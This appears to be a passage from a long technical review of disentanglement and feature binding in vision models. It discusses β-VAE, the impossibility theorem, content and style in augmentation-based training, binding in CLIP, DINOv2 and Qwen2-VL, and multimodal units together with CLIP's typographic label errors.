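Locatello and colleagues compared six measures of disentanglement, including the mutual information gap. For each factor, the gap is the amount of information the most informative coordinate gives about that factor, minus the amount the second most informative gives, divided by the total information in the factor. The score is the average gap over all factors. A score of 1 means that, for each factor, one coordinate reveals it completely and the others reveal nothing about it.

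In the four-animal example, category and texture each contain one bit of information. The table gives the gap for each. Its last column uses the symmetry definition, which here counts a change from cat to dog as a transformation.

| | Category gap | Texture gap | Score | Disentangled by symmetry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular code | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Perpendicular code, rotated 45° | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
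| Slanted code | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Interacting code | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | No |

In the rotated code, each number gives half a bit about category, so the gap is zero. In the slanted code, the first number is different for all four animals, so it gives as much information about texture as the second does. The interacting code scores higher than the rotated one even though category has no consistent direction in it. A low score therefore shows only that category and appearance don't have separate units, and they could still have separate directions.

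### What β-VAE rewards

β-VAE is the best-known attempt to learn a disentangled code from unlabelled images. It modifies the variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks. The encoder turns an image *x* into a mean *μ* and a spread *σ* for each coordinate, and the model draws a random value *z* = *μ* + *σε*, where *ε* is standard normal noise. The decoder then tries to reconstruct the image from these values. Training maximises

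E[log *p*(*x*|*z*)] − *β* · KL(*q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*z*))

The first term is the log probability that the decoder assigns to the original image, averaged over the random draws, so it rewards accurate reconstruction. In the second term, *q* is the distribution of codes that the encoder produces for the image, and *p* is a fixed distribution in which every coordinate is independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. KL measures how far *q* is from *p*. For each coordinate it equals ½(*μ*² + *σ*² − 1 − ln *σ*²), which is zero only if *μ* = 0 and *σ* = 1. A coordinate with those values for every image carries no information about the image.

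*β* therefore sets how strongly training penalises the model for encoding information about the image. With *β* = 1 the model is an ordinary VAE. Higher values make it encode less information, which often makes its reconstructions blurrier.

*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) offers a hypothesis about why limiting the information in the code should give each factor its own coordinate. Because the code is noisy, the decoder sometimes confuses images with neighbouring codes, which adds the least error if those images look alike. Factors also differ in how much they affect the pixels, so the model reconstructs images better if it encodes some factors more precisely than others. Since the model sets the noise separately for each coordinate, it can do this only by putting those factors on different coordinates. On images of a blob that varied only in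 its horizontal and vertical position, an ordinary VAE spread the two factors over four coordinates, while a β-VAE with *β* = 150 used two.

The researchers also gave a simplified model the true factors behind images of white shapes on a black background and gradually raised the amount of information it could use. At 3.1 nats (about 4.5 bits), its reconstructions showed only the shape's position. Size appeared by 7.3 nats, the shape's identity by 15.4 and its rotation by 23.8.

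The shape's identity is the closest thing to a category in these images, and the model encoded it only after position and size because it affects the pixels less. A model that learns by reconstructing pixels and can encode only limited information might therefore lose the difference between a cat and a dog before it loses the animal's position.

β-VAE also doesn't always find the factors people would choose. On photographs of celebrities, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues found one coordinate for skin colour and another for image saturation, but a third combined age with gender, running from elderly men to younger women.

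### Why the images don't settle it

Suppose a set of images varies only in size and brightness, and that the two are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. Define two new factors:

*a* = (size + brightness)/√2 and *b* = (size − brightness)/√2

The factors *a* and *b* are also independent and normally distributed, and together they determine the image. A program that draws pictures from *a* and *b* can produce the same images, with the same frequencies, as one that draws them from size and brightness. But a code with one coordinate for size and one for brightness is entangled with respect to *a* and *b*, because changing *a* alone changes both coordinates. The images alone don't determine which pair of factors a model should separate.

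The theorem extends this to any number of independent continuous factors, whatever their distributions. The proof converts each factor into a normally distributed one, rotates them all so that every new factor mixes all the old ones, and then undoes the conversion. Infinitely many rotations would work. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the result holds even with unlimited data.

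The proof doesn't cover two-valued factors, but the four animals illustrate the same problem. We can divide them into two pairs in three ways: cats against dogs, fur against porcelain, or the fur cat and porcelain dog against the other two. If all four animals are equally common, any two of these divisions are independent and together identify the animal. The interacting code uses the third division for its first number and texture for its second, so it is perfectly disentangled even though neither number represents category.

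A person would reject the third division because the two cats have similar outlines. A model could do the same if its design favoured keeping similar outlines together, but its designers would have to build in that assumption. The theorem shows that some such assumption is necessary, but it doesn't show that learning must fail in practice. According to the commentary, the theorem ignores structure that real images may have, and a model may naturally learn the right factors.

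Locatello and colleagues tested whether the assumptions built into existing methods are good enough. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images, using six methods, including β-VAE, each at six strengths and from 50 random starting points. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, method and strength together explained 59%, and the random starting point accounted for the rest.

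This matters more because the researchers found no way to pick out the good runs without labels. Settings that did well on one set of images were also a poor guide to what would work on another. On a new set, they did at least as well as a random choice 59.3% of the time if the measure of disentanglement stayed the same, and 54.9% of the time if the measure changed too.

Higher scores also didn't reliably let a classifier learn from fewer examples. The researchers caution that this might not hold for models trained with labels, since the models they tested didn't reliably produce disentangled codes.

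### Pairs and labels

A pair of images can rule out a code that single images cannot. Suppose a model sees the same cat in fur and in porcelain and learns that only one factor has changed. One number changes in the perpendicular code, but both change in the interacting code, so the pair rules out the interacting code. Video provides similar evidence because few factors change between frames. An agent that can move objects could produce such pairs itself, which is why Higgins, Amos and colleagues suggest that acting in the world would help to find natural factors.

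Labels also work, because if the fur cat and the porcelain cat are both labelled "cat", only one of the three divisions puts them in the same group. But labels help only with the properties that are labelled. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues compared β-VAE with a method that had labels for the viewing angle in pictures of chairs. The method with labels separated the angle but couldn't learn about the chair's width or leg style, which β-VAE found without labels.

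### What altered copies separate

Much self-supervised training gets its pairs by altering photographs, for example by cropping them or changing their colours. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, worked out what such training can separate. They suppose that each image *x* comes from content, which the alterations never change, and style, which they may change. An image and its altered copy are then

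*x* = *f*(content, style) and *x*′ = *f*(content, new style)

Training looks for an encoder *g* that minimises

E|*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x*′)|² − *H*(*g*(*x*))

The first term penalises any difference between the codes of the two copies, which pushes style out of the code. Alone, it would let the encoder give every image the same code. The second term prevents this by rewarding high entropy *H*, which means spreading the codes as evenly as possible, so the encoder scores best when it keeps all the content. Contrastive training approximates this objective by pulling together the codes of copies of the same image and pushing apart the codes of different images.

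The researchers prove that an encoder that minimizes the training loss captures all of the content and none of the style. The proof assumes unlimited data, that each image corresponds to exactly one combination of content and style, and that every style factor has some chance of changing. It allows style to depend on content (cats are usually furry, for example), which the theory behind β-VAE does not.

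The guarantee applies only to the content as a whole. Any reversible transformation of the content satisfies it, so the code may mix the content factors together, and a linear probe may be unable to read them. The guarantee also requires the code to have exactly as many coordinates as there are content factors. The researchers found that an encoder with extra coordinates uses them for style, because this raises the entropy. Current embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so the theorem gives no reason to expect them to discard all style information.

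To test the effect of common alterations, the researchers rendered scenes with seven kinds of object, including a teapot, a hare and a cow, and trained encoders with eight coordinates. None of the alterations changed the kind of object, so in theory every encoder should have kept that information. But a linear classifier identified the kind of object with an accuracy of only 0.42 after training with colour changes alone, and 0.28 with large crops alone, compared with 0.14 for guessing. The encoders seem to have matched the two copies by other things they shared. With large crops, for example, the classifier could read the colour of the background perfectly.

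Combining small crops with colour changes raised the score to 1.00. The researchers conclude that only the kind of object was still represented. That seems too strong, because the position of the spotlight could still be read with an *R*² of 0.93, and they had chosen that position independently of the kind of object.

### Content is whatever the alterations leave alone

von Kügelgen and colleagues emphasise that the choice of alterations implicitly defines content and style. For category and appearance, this means that the split will usually fall in the wrong place. Cropping and recolouring make position, size and colour into style. Shape and texture stay on the content side together with category. Nothing in the training tells the model that a fur cat and a porcelain cat belong together, since no crop turns fur into porcelain.

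Separating the two can also remove information that helps identify the category. A lemon and a lime have similar shapes, so training that treats colour as style discards one of the best ways to tell them apart.

Adding alterations that replace an object's texture would move texture into style. Shape is more difficult, because an alteration has to change a cat's shape without turning the cat into something else. Using photographs of two different cats as the pair would move everything that varies among cats into style, but choosing the pair requires knowing that both animals are cats, so this amounts to training with category labels. The content would still include whatever the cats in the training set have in common, such as Burge's generic cat-shape.

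### Do disentangled codes help with new combinations?

The main practical reason to pursue disentanglement is the hope that a model that has learned "cat" and "porcelain" separately will recognize a porcelain cat without having been trained on one. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) says the relationship between disentanglement and success on new combinations remains unclear, citing 2024 work by Montero and colleagues in which highly disentangled models still failed when the factors interacted. Texture and shape plausibly interact, since long fur blurs an animal's outline and porcelain leaves it sharp.

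*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) traces such failures to the layers that use the code. Networks that received separate factors as input overwrote them with memorised training data, then handled new combinations by overlaying what they had memorised. Such a network might draw a porcelain cat by overlaying a fur cat on a porcelain dog. Networks forced to render the separate factors generalised from less data.

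So a disentangled code is not enough if later layers can ignore its structure. This result doesn't conflict with the theorem about linear, perpendicular codes, which applies to simple classifiers and assumes that the code already represents the new combination correctly.

Models can also become partly disentangled without any special objective. Uselis and colleagues describe a 2024 study of CLIP models, which learn only to match images with captions. In that study, models with more disentangled image and text embeddings were more accurate on new pairings of attributes and objects. This correlation does not show that disentanglement improved accuracy, because better training could have improved both.

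It also doesn't show whether the amount or the variety of data made the difference. The impossibility theorem suggests that more unlabelled images alone wouldn't be enough. Captions are different because they reuse words across combinations, so a collection that includes "porcelain cat", "porcelain dog" and "black cat" provides something close to labels for each factor. Variety matters as well as quantity, because if every cat in the collection were furry, a model could match the word "cat" to fur, however many photographs it saw.

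### Category depends on shape

β-VAE aims to separate only independent factors. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues explicitly allow that dependent ones "can remain entangled". Category and position are close to independent, since a cat can appear almost anywhere in a picture. Category and coarse shape can be made independent by choosing round and long examples of each category, as Zeman and colleagues did. But the finer shape of the ears, muzzle and body is much of what makes something recognisable as a cat. No photographer can supply a cat with exactly the shape of a wooden spoon, so nobody can test a model on every combination of category and detailed shape.

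The symmetry definition has the same problem. Lengthening a cat's legs by 5% leaves it a cat, but doing so 50 times makes them more than 11 times as long. A group has to include every repetition of its changes, so stretches that preserve the category don't form one. We could define a group that only exchanges cat shapes for other cat shapes and dog shapes for other dog shapes, but we would need to know the categories first.

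Texture isn't always independent of category either. The porcelain cat in the running example counts as a cat because the category includes depictions of cats. If it included only living cats, a porcelain object couldn't belong to it.

The theory of content and style accounts for this better because it allows an individual cat's build to depend on its being a cat, but that dependence makes the result harder to interpret. In a simulation with five content factors and five style factors, von Kügelgen and colleagues could recover the content almost perfectly from the code in every condition. They could recover almost nothing about style (an *R*² of 0.07) when all the factors were independent and every style factor changed between copies. When the factors were correlated and style depended partly on content, the *R*² for style rose to 0.80. A code can therefore contain a good deal of information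 about style simply because content predicts style.

A bare label also reveals something about appearance, since someone who knows only that a picture shows a cat can guess that the animal has pointed ears. If accompaniment requires only that a code that reveals category also reveals something about appearance, then even a list of labels satisfies it. A more informative test is whether the code distinguishes a thin cat from a fat one, or a sitting cat from a standing one.

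It therefore makes sense to ask whether a model separates category from the ways cats differ from one another in shape, but little sense to ask whether it separates category from all of an object's shape. Even then, the same directions may not work for every category. One shift might represent the change from sitting to standing for both cats and dogs, but that change doesn't apply to teapots.

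## Does a model keep each category attached to the right object?

A vision transformer's patch vectors can hold almost all the information about which colour goes with which shape, but the class token, the single vector that summarises the image, holds much less of this information when the image is crowded. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recovered 92% of the information about which coloured shapes were present from DINOv2's patch vectors, and less than half from its class token. A model can also hold this information without using it. CLIP often can't tell a correct caption from one with the colours swapped, even though a linear probe can read from its image embedding which object has which colour.

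### Why a sum loses the pairing

As with the fur cat and the porcelain dog, adding up the category and appearance vectors of several objects loses track of which property belongs to which object. A red cube with a blue sphere gives

(red + cube) + (blue + sphere)

and a blue cube with a red sphere gives

(blue + cube) + (red + sphere)

The additive code works well for one object but fails once there are two. The sums for the two scenes contain the same four vectors, so no decoder can distinguish the scenes.

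The simplest solution is to keep a separate vector for each image patch, so that one vector encodes "red" and "cube" and another encodes "blue" and "sphere". This is enough if each object fits into one patch, but if the cube covers twenty patches, the network must also encode which patches belong together.

Object slots are a more direct solution. In Slot Attention (Locatello and colleagues, 2020), a small set of vectors, called slots, compete for the image patches over several rounds, and ideally each slot ends up representing one object. The slots are interchangeable, so none is reserved for a particular category, such as cubes. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) say in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* that this extra module makes a model harder to scale and train.

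A product code multiplies the properties of each object before adding the objects together. The interacting code could distinguish two-animal scenes because its first number was such a product. A fuller version, the tensor product, has a number for every pairing of a colour with a shape, so a weighted sum can still recover either property alone. But eight colours and eight shapes need 64 numbers, instead of 16 if they are coded separately, and adding eight textures raises this to 512 instead of 24.

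Finally, the network could add the same tag to every vector that belongs to one object. Feng and Steinhardt found tags like this in language models, where the tags link a name such as "Alice" to a fact such as "lives in Shanghai". Tags work only while the vectors stay separate. If the network adds them up, each scene's total contains the same colours, shapes and tags, and the network loses the pairing again.

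### CLIP and the swapped caption

Lewis et al. (2022) and Yuksekgonul et al. (2023) reported that CLIP often fails to attach properties to the right objects. Given a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle, it may score the caption "a blue square and an orange triangle" higher than the correct one. Yuksekgonul et al. compared CLIP to a bag of words, a list of the words in a text that ignores their order.

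These tests compare an image with a caption, so the failure could come from the image embedding, the text embedding or the match between them. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) investigated which in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. They first confirmed the failure on three sets of rendered scenes with two objects, where CLIP chose the correct caption over the swapped one with an accuracy of 0.50 to 0.56 (chance is 0.50).

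They then trained a linear probe for each kind of object, for example to predict the colour of the cube. On combinations that weren't in the training data, the probes were right 95–99% of the time from image embeddings and 99–100% from text embeddings. The researchers compare this with chance levels of 12% or 25%, but those baselines are too low, because a probe that detects which two colours are in the picture and picks one at random for the cube is right half the time. For a better comparison, they trained encoders to represent which properties were present without linking them to objects. Probes on those image embeddings reached 66%, far below CLIP's 96% on the same kind of scene.

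So CLIP's image embedding can't be just a sum of category and colour vectors. It must also contain an interaction part that depends on which colour goes with which category. But this part is less reliable in crowded scenes, where the probes' accuracy fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many.

A second experiment is limited evidence that a model pairs each object's color with its shape, because the task can be solved without pairing. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a classifier to detect a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, and it was over 80% accurate with up to 35 objects. They argue that a bag of words would barely change when the red sphere appears. But if the representation is a sum that preserves the number of each feature, a classifier can subtract the number of cubes from the number of red objects, which gives 0 without the red sphere and 1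 with it.

If both embeddings contain the pairing, the match may fail because they store it along different directions. Suppose the seventh number of an image embedding is 1 for one pairing and −1 for the other, while text embeddings store the pairing in their ninth number. CLIP's similarity score multiplies numbers in the same position, so the seventh number is never multiplied by the ninth, and both captions get the same score.

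Koishigarina and colleagues tested this by training one matrix to transform the text embeddings while leaving CLIP unchanged. Accuracy on the swapped captions rose to 0.94–0.97. This is convincing because no matrix could separate two captions with the same embedding. The transformation also raised the cosine similarity between the directions that text probes and image probes use from 0.09–0.20 to 0.65–0.78.

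The mismatch probably arises because CLIP's training rarely requires the pairing. The wrong captions in a batch describe other photographs, and few contain the right words in the wrong arrangement. On a benchmark of real photographs with swapped captions, however, the matrix raised accuracy only from 0.62 to 0.74. This was almost as good as retraining all of CLIP on such captions (0.75), but the embeddings themselves may still have lost some pairings in natural scenes.

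### How much fits into one vector

Huang and colleagues used a harder test, with up to 64 possible objects made from eight colours and eight shapes. Each image contained 18 of them, chosen to cover six colours and six shapes. In their test set, specifying which objects are present takes 39.9 bits on average. Of these, 7.0 bits specify which colours and shapes are present, and the rest specify how they are paired.

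A linear probe recovered 5.7 bits from DINOv2's class token, but only 0.3 bits of this was information beyond which colours and shapes were present. A probe that could also multiply pairs of numbers in the embedding recovered 17.9 bits, and a deep network recovered 19.4 bits, or 48.5% of the total. These figures are lower bounds, since a better decoder might find more.

The difference between linear and quadratic probes hints at how the class token stores the pairing. The researchers found that a quadratic probe worked nearly as well when all red objects shared one set of weights and all cubes shared another. They interpret this as a code that combines colour and shape. DINOv2 can't store most of the information as a literal tensor product, which is one such code, because a linear probe could read it.

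An embedding that records where each property occurs would fit better. Suppose it has two numbers for whether red is on the left or right, and two more for cubes. A red cube on the left gives (1, 0) for red and (1, 0) for cube. Multiplying the pairs entry by entry and adding the products gives 1. A blue cube on the left with a red sphere on the right gives (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the same calculation gives 0. No weighted sum of the four numbers can tell whether the red object is the cube when the objects can be on either side. The experiment shows how position could bind features even within a single vector, but it doesn't establish that DINOv2 works this way.

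A probe that first learned which patches to use recovered 36.8 bits, or 92.2%, from the patch vectors. When the target object was present, the patch with the highest weight was almost always on that object. The pairing is therefore easy to recover if the decoder can select a location and read both properties there. The objects didn't overlap, which must have helped. When Huang and colleagues lowered the camera in other scenes so that objects hid more of one another, the share of the pairing they could recover from the class token and average patch together fell from 58.7% to 45.0%.

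This suggests that separation and binding conflict mostly in summaries. A patch can encode colour and category in perpendicular directions without any risk of linking the cube's colour to a distant sphere.

### Which patches belong together?

Large objects cover many patches, and Li and colleagues asked whether transformers encode which ones go together. They trained a probe on pairs of patches from photographs to predict whether both lay on the same object. For patch vectors *x* and *y*, it computes

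*s* = *x*ᵀ*W*₁ᵀ*W*₂*y* + *b*

where *W*₁ and *W*₂ project the patches into a smaller space and their dot product measures how well they match. If one object's patches have the tag 1 and another's have −1, multiplying two tags gives 1 for the same object and −1 for different ones. Adding them gives 2, −2 or 0, and no single cut-off separates the 0 from both of the others. As expected, probes that only added the patches did worse.

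| Model | Same-object accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always answering "different" | 72.6% |
| Masked autoencoder | 76.3% |
| CLIP | 82.9% |
| Transformer trained on category labels | 84.2% |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% |

All of the models are transformers, so the differences between them suggest that training matters. The probe also did better than one that identified each patch's category and then compared the two categories, so DINOv2 doesn't merely group all the car patches together. But in a test picture with three red cars and a red boat, early layers grouped patches with similar surfaces, middle layers grouped patches from the same object, and later layers increasingly grouped all the cars together.

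There is some evidence that DINOv2 uses this information. Attention between patches correlated only weakly with the same-object score in the middle layers (0.16 to 0.20), so Li and colleagues took the part of each patch vector that their probe relied on and shuffled it among the patches of the same image. Scores for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2, and scores for labelling regions by category fell from 44.1 to 39.2. This isn't decisive, because that part of the vector may also contain other information, and shuffling almost anything useful would lower the scores.

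In the reverse experiment, giving every patch of an object the same average signal raised the score for outlining individual objects to 37.0 but slightly lowered the score for categories, to 43.6. This would be expected if the signal mainly helps to tell objects apart. But the researchers say they haven't established a causal link between binding and performance on later tasks.

High overall accuracy can also hide systematic errors, since two patches of the same object are usually close together. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the signal changes with the distance between patches. For the largest objects in DINOv3, the probability that the probe assigned two patches to the same object fell from 0.74 for neighbouring patches to 0.50 for those more than 22 patches apart. The decline was similar for smaller objects, appeared with three kinds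 of probe, and occurred in DINOv2 and CLIP.

Singal fits the decline with

*P*(same | *d*) = *ae*^(−*d*/*λ*) + *c*

where *d* is the distance in patches, *λ* sets how quickly the signal fades and *c* is the level it settles at. On a second set of photographs, *λ* was about 5.5 and *c* about 0.43. Singal treats *c* as binding that survives at any distance, though a probability of 0.43 shows this only if patches from different objects score lower at the same distance.

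More important for categories, the probes wrongly joined two objects more often if they belonged to the same class. The difference was 12 to 13 percentage points, about twice what we would expect from the similarity of the patches, and it remained after matching for distance and size. A model might therefore separate a fur cat from a porcelain dog but confuse which of two cats is furry.

### Finding a colour by its place

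The best evidence that a model uses a tag to connect properties comes from Qwen2-VL-7B, which handles text as well as pictures. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) gave the model a picture of several coloured shapes and a caption that described all but one, and had it complete the caption. In the model's middle layers, the vector at the end of the caption mainly reflected the missing object's position. A few layers later, it reflected the object's colour and shape. The model seemed to locate the object first and then use its position to retrieve those properties.

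To test this, they changed the model's keys. In attention, each patch has a key, which determines how much other vectors draw on that patch, and a value, which supplies the information they receive. The researchers averaged the difference between keys at two positions over many pictures, which should cancel out differences in colour and shape. They added this average difference to the keys of one object and subtracted it from those of the other. When asked for the first object's colour, the model now gave the second's. The swap was 93–99% effective in the layers that retrieve features, and much less effective in earlier layers.

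Position tags also explain some of the model's mistakes. The model completed the caption correctly 99% of the time when nine objects each had their own colour and shape, but 89% of the time when the nine objects were made from only three colours and three shapes. With sixteen objects, sharing features lowered accuracy from 79% to 59%. The position information was weaker in the pictures with shared features, and replacing it with the average from clearer pictures recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Since the replacement effectively gave the model the missing object's position, the rest of the loss must have another cause, such as retrieving the wrong colour from the right place.

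Assouel and colleagues tested one model on neatly spaced grids, so it is unclear how well this works when a cat sits in front of a dog. The tags also don't show that the model represents colour and shape separately. The model uses the tags to find the right patches, but those patches' vectors could still mix the two properties.

### Is there anything that the properties belong to?

On the standard philosophical view, as Cohen describes it in *Multimodal binding as mereological co-constituency*, perception binds green to triangular by attributing both to the same individual. Burge's "that F" account of perceptual states has this structure. The usual example in people is an object file.

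Quilty-Dunn argues in *Sensory Binding Without Sensory Individuals* that attribution isn't the only way to bind properties. A photograph of a marble cylinder and a wooden cube differs from one of a wooden cylinder and a marble cube, though neither photograph contains a separate symbol for either object. He proposes that icons such as photographs bind properties by coordination. A pixel has a hue, a brightness, a saturation and two spatial coordinates, so it occupies one point in a five-dimensional space. Coordination differs from attribution in having no direction. "Bananas are yellow" attributes yellowness to bananas and not the reverse, whereas in the point (3, 4) neither number is attributed to the other.

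Quilty-Dunn infers that human vision can bind features without attention or object files, mainly from an experiment by Mordkoff and Halterman (2008). People responded to a coloured shape in the middle of a display and ignored the shapes beside it. Certain combinations of colour and shape at the sides tended to appear when a particular button was correct, and these combinations affected people's performance even though people weren't attending to them. The experiment used simple colours and shapes, so it doesn't show that categories can be bound in this way.

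The patch vectors of a transformer closely resemble coordination. Each has values along directions for colour, texture and position, and nothing in the vector marks one of these as the subject and the others as its properties. The comparison works less well for category. A patch of grey fur has its own colour, but it counts as part of a cat only because of the patches around it, and attention brings in information from those patches. The vector therefore combines information from several parts of the scene, whereas a pixel records a single point. Coordination also leaves open what makes a representation accurate or inaccurate, as Quilty-Dunn admits, and that question is at least as hard for networks.

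The same-object signal relates patches to each other without picking out an object they all belong to, so it falls short of attribution, even though it may look closer to it. It also behaves differently from identity. If the first patch is on the same object as the second, and the second is on the same object as the third, then the first and third are on the same object too. But a signal that fades with distance can connect each patch of a long snake to the next without connecting its head to its tail.

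Object slots come closer to attributing a category to a particular object, because each slot is meant to represent one object. But a slot's vector may still mix colour and category together, so a model can represent objects separately without having a separate symbol for each property.

Qwen2-VL's position tags are the strongest candidate for something like attribution in an ordinary pretrained model. They are largely independent of colour and shape, and changing them changes which colour the model assigns to a named shape. However, they seem to pick out places. They therefore fit the philosopher Austen Clark's account of attribution, in which vision assigns features to locations, better than they fit object files, which follow an object as it moves. Still pictures can't show whether a tag belongs to an object or a location. In a video where a red cube and a blue sphere swap places, the cube's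 tag should move with the cube if it belongs to the object, but stay behind and pick out the sphere if it belongs to the location.

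## Can a model hold a category with no appearance at all?

Single units in a vision model can respond to a thing almost regardless of how it looks, but the embeddings that contain those units still encode appearance. One unit in CLIP responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider", which share no relevant shape. Yet when researchers write a wrong label across a photograph, a linear probe on CLIP's embedding can identify the written word with over 99% accuracy, so the embedding represents written words and visible objects differently.

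A representation of a category can fairly be said to leave out appearance if it carries only information that follows from the category. This standard relies on a distinction that Quilty-Dunn takes from the philosopher Fred Dretske. The information that something is scarlet "nests" the information that it is red, because anything scarlet is red. The word "cat" meets the standard, even though it hints at what cats look like, but a vector that also encodes that this cat is white or sitting does not.

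### Photographs, drawings and sketches

One way to test for such a code is to change an object's appearance and check whether the network's response stays the same. Singer, Seeliger and colleagues (2022), in *From photos to sketches*, used photographs of 42 objects and a professional artist's line drawings and sketches of the same objects. The drawings changed colour and texture but kept the contours of the photographs. The sketches also distorted the contours and the sizes of some parts.

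The researchers tested three versions of VGG-16, a convolutional network. The first was trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the second on copies of them with altered textures. The third was made by training the later layers of the first version further on about 51,000 drawings. The table shows how often each version and people named the object correctly.

| | Photographs | Drawings | Sketches |
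|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on photographs | 79% | 14% | 2% |
| Trained on altered textures | 79% | 50% | 14% |
| Further trained on drawings | 86% | 79% | 21% |
| People | 97% | 96% | 90% |

To find out where the first network went wrong, the researchers made a table of dissimilarities between objects for each kind of image, then compared the tables layer by layer. The match between photographs and drawings increased up to the fourth of five pooling layers, then fell sharply. The match between photographs and sketches was weaker and fell almost to zero by the second-to-last layer. In an untrained network, the matches also increased but didn't fall afterwards, so the architecture explains part of the increase, and training on photographs seems to cause the fall.

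These tables can match even if a cat has different codes in a photograph and a drawing, because each table compares objects only within one kind of image. The researchers also trained linear classifiers to tell natural objects from man-made ones. A classifier trained on photographs did no better than chance on drawings in any layer they tested, although one trained on drawings worked on sketches. Similarly, in the slanted code, cat and dog are equally far apart in fur and in porcelain, but a probe trained on the fur animals fails on the porcelain cat. With only 42 objects, the researchers could have missed a weak transfer from photographs to drawings.

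The human brain handles the change from photographs to drawings better than vision models do. *The Spatiotemporal Neural Dynamics of Object Recognition* reports that category information emerges in the brain about as fast for abstract drawings as for colour photographs.

Newer networks also do better, even with very schematic drawings. In *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues (2026) used 24 items, each shown as a photograph, a contour drawing and a minimal drawing made only of segments, triangles, squares and ellipses. The minimal fish, for example, was an ellipse with a triangle. For each image, they ranked the images in another style by their distance from it in the network's embedding space. The matching item would rank first for a perfect network and 12.5th on average by chance.

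The best network, a version of DINOv3, had an average rank of 2.2. People are assigned a rank of 1 because anyone can recognise the drawings immediately. DINO-style self-supervised training produced the best ranks, followed by training on captions and then training on category labels, though these methods also tend to use different amounts of data. DINOv3 learned from images alone, so a network doesn't need language to connect a photograph of a fish with an ellipse and a triangle.

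But the ellipse and triangle still look something like a fish, with a rounded body and a tail at one end. Both they and the sketches fit Burge's generic fish-shape, so even a network that matches photographs with drawings very well may be matching them by shape.

### Units that respond to words and pictures

A written name doesn't look like the thing it names, so it can help test whether a model represents a category separately from appearance. In 2005, Quiroga and colleagues reported that some neurons in the human brain respond to a particular person, such as the actress Halle Berry, whether the patient sees a photograph, a drawing or the person's written name. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported similar units in CLIP, including one for Spider-Man. By contrast, a unit that detects people in Inception v1, an older image classifier,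 did not respond significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

The words in these tests are part of the image, so CLIP's vision network receives them as pixels, like a photograph. They are a better test than captions, which CLIP's text network processes. The text network's vector for "cat" leaves out what any particular cat looks like only because it never receives an image. That network is not a visual system, so it can't be a counterexample to a claim about vision.

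Burge's generic shapes can't easily accommodate the Spider-Man unit. We could define a generic shape as whatever makes the unit fire and include the letters of "spider" in it, but then no response to an image could count against the claim. The better objection is that the unit may not represent a category at all. Spider-Man isn't a spider, yet the unit responds to both. Other units also respond to associated things, though more weakly. A Barack Obama unit responds to Michelle Obama, and a "morning" unit responds to pictures of breakfast. Goh and colleagues therefore compare the units to topics, such as those a language model might learn from words that occur together.

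Another unit responds to the colour yellow and to images of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". Yellow is part of an object's appearance, so units for categories aren't the only ones that respond to both words and pictures. Training on captions seems to make some units respond this way to anything people often write about, whether or not it is a kind of object.

Even a unit that responded only to spiders, in every format, would be just one number in the embedding. Other units in CLIP's final convolutional layer respond to colours, art styles and bits of spelling such as "-ing". The layer as a whole, like the perpendicular code, therefore still contains a good deal of information about how the image looks.

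### Objects with the wrong label

Written words can also override what is visible. When Goh and colleagues overlaid the word "iPod" eight times on a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. According to OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a unit for finance responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and activating it can make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark on which written labels reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26%.

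The errors could occur even if a written "iPod" and a visible iPod produced codes with nothing in common, so they don't show that the two codes are the same. Suppose the caption "iPod" has the vector (1, 1), a photograph of an iPod has (1, 0), and an image of the written word has (0, 1). CLIP's similarity score multiplies the matching numbers in two vectors and adds the products, so the caption scores 1 with both images, even though the images' vectors are perpendicular.

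In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) investigated how the written word gets into the embedding. They wrote a wrong label at a random place on each photograph and trained linear probes on the class token at every layer, some to identify the object and others to identify the label. The object gradually became easier to identify across the layers. The label was hard to identify in the early layers, then became much easier in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the probes identified the label with over 99% accuracy in all the models tested.

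This is evidence against a code that keeps only the categories. If the embedding were just the sum of "meerkat" and "iPod", with no record of which was pictured and which was written, a meerkat labelled "iPod" would have the same embedding as an iPod labelled "meerkat". A probe for the label could then only guess between the two words. The embedding must therefore mark the written word in some way, even if only by representing it more strongly.

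The written word also reaches the class token by a partly separate route. Each attention step uses several heads, which mix the vectors with different weights, and a few heads in the later layers draw heavily on patches that contain writing. Hufe and colleagues removed what some of these heads contribute to the class token, choosing at most about 10% of each model's heads. Accuracy improved by up to 22% on a set of mislabelled photographs and fell by less than 1% on the ordinary versions. Keeping the heads but making them draw less on those patches also weakened the effect of the labels. According to *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) had already shown that CLIP's processing of words can be separated from its processing of visible objects.

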